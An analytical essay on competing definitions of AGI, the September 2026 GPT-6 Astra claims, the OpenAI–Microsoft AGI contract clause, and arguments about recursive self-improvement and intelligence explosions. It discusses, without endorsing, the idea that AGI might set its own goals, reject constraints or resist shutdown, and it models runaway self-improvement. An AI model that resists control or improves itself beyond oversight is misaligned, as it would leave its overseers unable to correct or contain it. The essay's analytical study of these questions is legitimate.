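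DeepMind's newer framework comes closest to including goal setting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, March 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing an error and changing strategy. Executive functions are the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour, including planning and suppressing habitual responses. The first one listed is "goal setting and maintenance".

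Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Then they give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally they plot the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system that scores below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though the framework still calls for further scrutiny.

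It defines goal setting as the ability to "set and maintain goals to organize and direct action". Tidying a messy project might require this, since someone has to decide what to finish first. The definition doesn't distinguish such intermediate goals from final aims, and any test of it begins with an evaluator assigning a task. Deception is also listed as an ability, under social skills, with a note that it could be harmful. A system that meets the standard can deceive, but whether it does so depends on what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, "not just what the system can do but what it will tend to do", which they leave to separate evaluations.

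### The requirements compared

Learning has its own column in the table, so "self-improvement" covers only self-modification and AI research on successors. "Goal setting" means choosing final aims.

| Definition | Autonomy | Learning | Self-improvement | Goal setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Yes, in doing the work | Not stated, though many jobs need it | No | No |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Only in choosing actions | Yes, in effect, to do well in unfamiliar environments | No | No, the reward comes from outside |
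| Chollet (2019) | No | Yes, it is what he measures | No | No |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | No, rated separately | Yes | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | No | Yes, through memory storage | No, "Recursive AI" is separate | No |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | No | Yes | No, beyond correcting errors and choosing how to learn | Ability to set goals, final aims not specified |

Learning is a common requirement, but only the charter requires autonomy as such, where it means unsupervised work. No definition in the table requires a system to rewrite itself or do AI research, and none mentions rejecting constraints. So it doesn't follow from any of these definitions that an AGI will set its own goals and refuse ours.

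These definitions don't require a system to improve itself or resist shutdown, but systems that meet them might well do so because of how people train and use them.

Someone who expects AGI to improve itself and reject constraints would also have more reason to worry about a system that meets the charter than about one that scores 100 per cent on the Hendrycks tests. A system that meets the charter already works unsupervised across most of the economy, so a bad tendency could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed, whereas one that only passes the tests might never have been used for real work.

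### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Days earlier, Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term".

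Huang's statement that AGI had arrived followed a few days later. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, which gave him a commercial interest in making it. Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Because Brockman's claim allows for any of three models, it can't depend much on what Astra can do.

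The strongest case for calling Astra AGI uses Chollet's definition. On ARC-AGI-3, where human testers solve essentially everything, the same Astra model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another. The lower score came with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. This harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher score came with a "provider adapter", which let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

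The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for ranking Astra against other companies' models, but there is a good case for using 99.9 per cent to compare it with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that this is like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Keeping one's reasoning through a single game is still far less than long-term memory. The Hendrycks tests measure what the system remembers from yesterday, which even a perfect game score wouldn't show.

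ARC Prize said that Astra represents "meaningful progress" but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Business Standard reports that this is because the benchmark's games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

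Walsh is probably right about the trivial failures, but their importance depends on the definition of AGI. Astra falls short of Legg's minimal AGI if it fails even one cognitive task that people can typically do. A system could fail many children's puzzles and still meet the charter's definition by outperforming people at most paid work.

Astra's results on work are mixed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes per task. Astra scored lower on realistic office work (59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam) and on automating workflows with many steps (41.4 per cent on AutomationBench). Astra has clearly moved towards the "highly autonomous" part of the charter, but these percentages don't compare it with the people who do such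 work, so they can't show that it outperforms them. The Swiss newspaper Blick noted in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that most of the performance figures came from OpenAI itself, and that no single result on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of real occupational tasks, settled the matter.

The other definitions are even harder to apply. Nobody can calculate Astra's score on Legg and Hutter's formula. The most recent model that Hendrycks and colleagues scored when they published their definition was GPT-5, and its 57 per cent, now a year old, is little evidence about a model released since. Applying *Levels of AGI* or DeepMind's ten faculties would require Astra's percentile among people across the whole range of abilities, because good results in mathematics and coding don't show how it performs on the others.

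The AGI Society compared Astra with a long history of proposed tests and again found patchy results. It states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which tests whether a program can originate something its design doesn't explain. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

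Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", which felt to him like an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He pointed to a test he had proposed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Business Today reports that, by his count, Astra meets one or two. His complaint is fair, though his own test is one of many and is stricter than the charter. On the published evidence, Astra comes close to human performance at learning unfamiliar games, but nobody has shown that it meets any of the broader definitions.

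### Claims after September

The business professor Ethan Mollick used a narrower definition when he tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a later model than Astra. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. His definition deliberately excludes the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. From a single prompt, Fable turned his small USB keyboard into a games console, using the code of two existing apps to work out how to control it. When he told it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a newsletter for equipment sales reps. He judged it "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Mollick at least says what he is testing for, but one user's trials are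 far from a controlled comparison with experts.

By November the debate had moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't identify the model or offer specific evidence. Even if the proof is correct, it is one achievement in one field by a person and a machine together, which falls far short of superintelligence.

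Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot could match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reader who answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Driving needs some kind of body, so most definitions of AGI would leave it out. LeCun's comparison of 20 hours with billions of hours of driving data is more relevant, because it is Chollet's point about efficiency. The reader's answer is also fair by Chollet's measure, which accounts for what a learner already knew.

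### Values in the definitions

An argument by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues may explain why these disputes fail to converge. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines machine intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. The charter favours paid work over unpaid care. Leaving out physical tasks favours mental skills over manual ones. Testing one system at a time treats intelligence as something individuals have, although people solve many problems in groups.

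Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think even definitions that aim to be neutral involve choices about what matters. They point to *Levels of AGI*, which set out to provide a common language for comparing models. In it, Morris and her co-authors insist on counting things people value beyond money, and they reject Suleyman's $1 million test partly because of the risks of building AI to pass it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to such choices as long as people make them openly, and they want the public to have a say, since companies now make most of them.

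Legg and Hutter, like most of the field, treat intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a definition that instead counts the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that was intelligent in this sense could form its own view of its orders and perhaps resist them. Whether people should want such a machine is, they say, a question of values.

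Even if nearly all of this is right, claims about AGI need not be a matter of taste. Legislators weigh safety against freedom when they set the alcohol limit for drivers, and reasonable countries choose different limits. Once the limit is set, a blood test shows whether a driver is over it. Similarly, people can argue about whether AGI should mean the ability to do paid work or to learn quickly, then check whether Astra meets the definition they chose. The problem in September was that Brockman and Huang had not first settled what AGI should mean.

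People's values also can't settle what a machine will do. If everyone agreed to reserve the term AGI for systems that question their orders, no existing model would become more rebellious, and some that people now call AGI would no longer count as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the principle that settling open empirical questions through definitions is bad practice. They raise it about whether AGI must think the way people do, but it applies equally well to whether AGI would reject its constraints.

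## AGI as a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Until April 2026, AGI was also a legal term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft financed OpenAI and in return could use and sell its technology, but only technology that fell short of AGI. Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration at Microsoft's expense.

Under terms that the companies announced in 2025, OpenAI would also pay Microsoft part of its revenue until AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's share at roughly 20 per cent. If OpenAI took in a hypothetical $50 billion a year, Microsoft would receive about $10 billion for each year without AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about OpenAI declaring AGI prematurely. OpenAI had reasons to hold back, since it relied on Microsoft's data centres and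 could expect a lawsuit, but the mere possibility of a declaration gave it bargaining power.

The companies announced the main terms but did not publish the contract. Its best-known test of AGI, a profit of about $100 billion, became public through leaked documents.

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained in the announcement that it needed a lot of money for computing power. It planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft rather than build a product to cover its costs, because building a product would have meant changing its focus.

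Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI as a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. It would be "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI need only outperform people at most economically valuable work. Calling AGI a tool also implies that it would do what its users want rather than choose its own aims.

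Brockman's description wouldn't have helped a judge decide where "pre-AGI" technology ended. In 2019 that hardly mattered, since OpenAI had no product close to the line. It also had another way to keep technology from Microsoft. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would withhold even pre-AGI technology if licensing it went against OpenAI's mission.

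### The board's declaration and the profit test

By 2023 OpenAI had published a procedure for deciding when it had "attained AGI". VentureBeat reported that the six members of the company's nonprofit board would make that decision, using the charter's definition. AGI would then fall outside the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft, which "only apply to pre-AGI technology".

According to The Decoder, which cited the Financial Times, OpenAI originally added the clause as a safeguard against commercial use of a potentially powerful technology. A nonprofit with a duty to humanity, rather than shareholders, would hold AGI. The clause restricts companies, and it assumes that whoever owns AGI can decide what happens to it.

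VentureBeat asked what it would mean for half a dozen people to decide on everyone's behalf whether AGI had been reached. They would have had a lot of discretion, because the charter doesn't specify which work counts as valuable or how to measure whether a machine outperforms people at it. They also oversaw a company that would benefit if they decided AGI had been reached.

In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in California and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June, before any judge ruled on the question, and later filed a different one in federal court. Hendrycks and colleagues later devised tests on which GPT-4 fell far short of AGI, but a judge would have had only the charter's wording to apply.

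In December 2024, The Information described leaked documents in which OpenAI had given investors a firmer definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

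The phrase "maximum total profits" refers to OpenAI's cap on what investors could earn. The first investors in its for-profit arm could receive up to 100 times their investment. The $100 billion was therefore the total that investors could claim, and it did not come from research on intelligence. In effect, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay investors the full amount they could claim.

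WIRED reported in 2025 that the contract called this threshold "sufficient AGI", and that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had reached it. If so, the contract contained two ways to establish that AGI had been reached. OpenAI's board could declare it alone under the charter, but needed Microsoft's agreement to pass the profit test.

The clause may also have made it awkward for OpenAI to publish research on what AGI is. Fortune (2024) discussed OpenAI's five-level scale of progress towards AGI. Level four is AI that helps to invent things, and the top level is AI that can do the work of an organisation. It was unclear which level counted as AGI. WIRED reported the following year that OpenAI had not released a paper it had written on levels of AI capability, and that some people thought the paper could complicate a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to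 protect the partnership. The worry was still reasonable, because a company that publishes a detailed scale and places its best model at level two will have trouble telling a court six months later that the model is AGI.

### The expert panel

As OpenAI's costs grew, the clause became a problem for both OpenAI and Microsoft, because few investors want to finance a technology they will lose access to once it reaches AGI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was considering changes that would let Microsoft keep investing in it and using its technology after AGI. Sam Altman said the company had never expected to become a product company or to need so much money, and that "if we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure."

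The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, according to Microsoft (2025). AGI now affected different rights in different ways:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
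- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft's Azure would remain the only cloud service to offer developers direct access to OpenAI's models until AGI.

The first of these changes reversed the original purpose of the clause. In 2019 and 2023 AGI was the technology that Microsoft could not have, and now it could have AGI for several years. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. (Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wants strict limits on how far such systems act by themselves.)

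The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition they would apply. Transformer noted that both the procedure and the definition remained unclear. The process also began with a declaration by OpenAI, and the published terms gave Microsoft no way to convene the panel if OpenAI built AGI but didn't declare it. Microsoft would rarely want to do so, though, since verification would cost it money.

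The Decoder pointed out that both chief executives thought little of the term their agreement depended on. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had earlier been dismissive of companies declaring their own AGI milestones. A vague term can still be useful in a contract because it lets two sides sign when they disagree about the future, but they have to argue about its meaning later, when more money is at stake.

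On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their relationship had not changed. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. The contract therefore contained a definition, but neither the statement nor the October announcement gave its wording, so it is unclear whether the panel would have judged AGI by profits, tasks or something else.

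### The end of the clause

The question stopped mattering two months later, when the companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. The announcement by Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, though other companies could now have one too. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

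Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead, though Willison inferred this from the phrase about technology progress and added "as far as I can tell". Brockman largely confirmed it in September at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. He said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

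The newsletter places the briefing 129 days after the amended deal and implies that the two are connected. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed the contract so it could make the claim, and both companies had other reasons to want fixed dates, a cap and more freedom to work with other partners. But the change did make the claim much less consequential. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, about a fifth, would have depended on the panel's decision. By September, Brockman could make the claim without anyone having to verify it.

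OpenAI also offered little evidence for the claim under its own charter's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of occupational tasks, which is closer to the charter's wording than a mathematics exam. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on GDPval.

### Two cases that split the tests

Two hypothetical systems show how much these tests differ. Suppose first that OpenAI builds a system that, without supervision, does every cognitive task better than most people who do it for a living. An hour of its work costs $39 in chips and electricity, and competition from other companies holds the price at $40. At a profit of $1 an hour, the system would have to work 100 billion hours to earn $100 billion. That is as much as 50 million people work in a year, at 2,000 hours each. If a rise in electricity prices pushed the cost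 to $41 while the price stayed at $40, the system would never earn the $100 billion, even though it could still do all the same tasks.

Suppose OpenAI builds a program that can only design weight-loss drugs. It can't write a letter or add up a bill, but it earns $10 billion a year for ten years.

| Test | Published or leaked | Who decides | Does every task, earns little | Designs drugs, earns $100 billion |
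|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cognitive task a human can do | Not part of the known contract | Nobody in particular | AGI | Not AGI |
| The charter's definition (2023 terms) | Published | OpenAI's board | AGI, unless "outperform" includes cost | Not AGI |
| About $100 billion in profits (2023 terms) | Leaked | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Not AGI | AGI |
| Expert panel (October 2025) | Process published, definition not | Independent experts, after OpenAI declares AGI | Unknown | Unknown |
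| April 2026 terms | Published | Nobody | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |

As a test of general intelligence, the profit test gives the wrong answer in both cases. The reported wording makes this worse because it refers to "systems" in the plural. On one reading, ten narrow programs that could each earn $10 billion would together count as AGI.

A lawyer could still defend the test. Insurers call a car a "total loss" when repairs would cost more than the car is worth, even if it still drives, because the term exists to settle who pays. Likewise, "sufficient AGI" set the point at which investors would have received enough return on their money. The test also avoided arguments over which humans and which tasks count, which would have been hard to litigate.

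This defence works better for profits already earned than for the test as reported. An accountant can check whether OpenAI has made $100 billion, but under the leaked wording its systems need only have "the ability" to make it. Judging that requires a forecast of prices, costs and competitors over many years. OpenAI would have had reason to make an optimistic forecast and Microsoft a pessimistic one, so the companies could have had much the same dispute as before.

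### Amazon's conditions

In February 2026, as the AGI clause with Microsoft neared its end, The Information reported that Amazon might invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the other $35 billion dependent on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone. The two companies were still negotiating, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to The Standard.

The official announcement two days later was vaguer. According to OpenAI (2026), the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". The commitment letter, which is part of Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), sets out three ways for the money to arrive:

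1. Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it chose.
2. It had to buy all of them within five business days of receiving a "Mandatory Funding Notice".
3. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI prepared to list its shares.

The companies blacked out the event that would allow OpenAI to send a funding notice, along with certain "specified events" and commercial conditions. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a later Amazon disclosure that refers only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones".

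GeekWire reported that The Verge and others had speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI, but took Altman's remark to CNBC to mean that it wasn't: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That remark rules out a contract like Microsoft's, in which rights end at AGI, but not Amazon's reported condition, under which AGI would have triggered a payment.

Amazon then paid without waiting for a listing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon gave no reason. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article based on the Financial Times, describes the two conditions as a listing and the launch of an innovative product, and states that OpenAI had met neither.

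The instalments support that account. A funding notice would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the $13.7 billion was probably a voluntary purchase. The purchase is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI, even if AGI was the hidden milestone. The claim that AGI was the milestone still rests on anonymous sources, who described the terms before anyone had signed them.

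### Self-improvement and control

None of the tests in the companies' announcements or the leaked documents mentions self-improvement, choosing one's own aims or resisting being switched off. The charter's definition requires autonomy only in doing the work, and profits made in any way would have counted toward the profit test. The expert panel might have used a different definition, but neither company has given any sign of one.

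The October 2025 terms came closest to addressing self-improvement and constraints in two provisions, both about rights to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's licence to post-AGI models was conditional on "appropriate safety guardrails", but these played no part in deciding whether a system was AGI. The terms also classed as research any models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. This category may well have included an unreleased system built to design OpenAI's next models. The contract would then have treated that system as a trade secret, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to it at AGI or in 2030.

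Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, a goal much closer to self-improvement. The Decoder reports that they intend to define what that means when the time comes, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". They evidently regard AI that does AI research as a separate milestone, and nothing in the published terms with Microsoft depended on it.

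This does not show that the companies thought AGI was safe, because contracts leave out many things that worry the people who sign them. The 2019 announcement stated that AGI had to be "deployed safely and securely", and the clause began as a way to keep AGI out of commercial hands.

Still, the licence suggests that the companies expected AGI to be controllable. Microsoft negotiated for rights to post-AGI models until 2032, which are worth paying for only if OpenAI can hand the models over and Microsoft can put them to work. If AGI by definition rejected its owners' limits, a licence to use it would be worth little. The companies could be wrong about how AGI will behave, and they had commercial reasons to be optimistic. But for years, with billions of dollars depending on the term, they used it to mean a product that somebody would own.

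## The view that AGI could improve itself

The contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft left out self-improvement, but the task definition of AGI seems to imply it. People design AI systems by reading results, coming up with changes, writing code and choosing the next experiment. These are all cognitive tasks, so a system that can do every cognitive task a human can do can design AI. If it designs a better system, that system can design an even better one.

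The argument depends on reading the definition as comparing AGI with experts, since the typical adult can't do AI research. Even then, it's unclear how far or how fast AGI would improve itself.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The classic form of the argument comes from a paper by Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good didn't take the machine's obedience for granted. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control (passage reprinted in Gizmodo).

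The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises so that critics could say which one they reject:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

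Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Some methods can't be extended. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain into a computer more and more accurately wouldn't produce anything smarter than the brain either. Developers can extend machine learning, though, by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer.

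The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it's true, a machine 10 per cent smarter than its designer can build one that is 10 per cent smarter again, and so on. If it's false, each gain might be only half the last, falling from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5. The machines would then keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 per cent smarter than the original designer.

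Chalmers finds the thesis plausible. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is good evidence that small differences in ability can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that they continue to matter as a field matures, since many of the basic ideas in computing were still undiscovered when Turing worked.

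Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, such as programming, if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability. The argument therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. He adds that the process could in principle start from a system well below the human level, provided it was good at improving itself. If programming drove the explosion, other abilities would rise only as far as they depend on programming, and he doubts that happiness or wisdom would rise as readily as science.

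### Matching people instead of surpassing them

Good's argument concerns a machine that far surpasses every human, so it doesn't directly apply to AGI, which only has to match them. A system exactly as good as one AI researcher would contribute as much as one more researcher, and laboratories regularly hire researchers without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Copies help to close the gap. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips to run 50,000 copies of an AGI that is as good as any one of them. The laboratory would then have 51 times as many researchers, even though no copy is better than the humans. Each copy could be made in minutes, while a human researcher takes more than twenty years to train.

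Speed would also help an AGI improve itself. In 2007, Hall assumed that chips would keep improving at their usual rate and calculated that, ten years after the first human-level program appeared, the same program would work about 1,000 times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could then research and write a book in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

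Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" that requires no gain in intelligence. Suppose chip designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work. Once human-level AI does the designing, the first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. If nothing else slowed the work, the infinite series of doublings would finish within four years. But physical limits would stop it long before then, as would the time needed to build factories, which faster thinking does little to shorten.

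Hall gives the best argument that many human-level minds could achieve more than one. An individual scientist forgets things, grows old and dies, but there seems to be no upper limit on what the scientific community can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, they can build a machine that works like the whole community. He still wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 would take off. That worry is fair for definitions of AGI that require only average human ability, because a million average adults with unlimited time might not invent a better learning algorithm, though a million AI researchers plausibly would.

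### When improvement feeds on itself

Copies and speed give research a large push, but a push can fade. Whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards depends on how quickly improvement gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study this with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s. Its basic equation is:

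dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the ability of the AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, R is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, the laboratory with 51 times its old staff progresses only about seven times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvement becomes as ability rises. If β is 0, a fixed amount of effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, the same effort adds a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

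While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does it, R depends on A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, so better AI means proportionately more research. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is larger than β, doublings get shorter. Here are three cases with λ set to 1, in which the first doubling takes a year:

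| λ/β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | About 53 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | About 6 years |

Ten doublings make A about 1,000 times as large. In the first case, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years, even though AI improves itself the whole time. In the last case, the tenth doubling takes about four months, and A would become infinite a little over nine years after the start. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth.

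Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used to train AI. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for abilities that reach infinity in finite time. They point out that Good thought machines designing machines would be enough for an explosion, although in the models they discuss, such a system can still fizzle out.

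They put the ratio λ/β at about 1, which is the dividing line. During steady progress, the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (their measure of A) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year.

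Other estimates give quite different answers. Cunningham and colleagues list one that puts efficiency growth at 2.5 times a year for the largest models, counting only pretraining, the first stage of training. Another puts it at 10 times a year for the whole training process. If research effort triples annually, the ratio is about 0.8 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. The published figures are therefore compatible with progress in AI research either dying down or growing explosively.

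Much of the data is also old. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study, done before coding agents did much research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than before and efficiency isn't, the true ratio is below 1.

None of these conditions is defined in terms of AGI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this explicit with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use to predict whether an outbreak will spread. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of systems. The paper finds that crossing this threshold "need not occur at any particular level of model capability" and can happen before anyone sees an acceleration. A laboratory could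 therefore cross it with a narrow AI system that does research, or build AGI and still be below it.

### Harder ideas and scarce computers

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in many industries. They estimate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is extraordinary, so its defenders need to provide strong evidence for it.

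Thorstad is right that Good was too quick to write "unquestionably". But diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out an explosion, because the growth equation already includes them through β. Whenever β is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The chip industry kept doubling density for decades by hiring more people, and AI could supply extra researchers much faster than universities can. Thorstad's objection succeeds if β stays above λ, but the estimates above don't show this.

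Scarce computing power may be the more serious obstacle. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A laboratory that suddenly had 50,000 more researchers would have no more chips, and the new researchers would themselves need chips to run on. They might choose their experiments better, but many would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

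How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. Economists have tried to find out by studying how laboratories reacted when the relative prices of staff and computing changed, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both. Such a survey would be cheap, so it's strange that nobody has published one.

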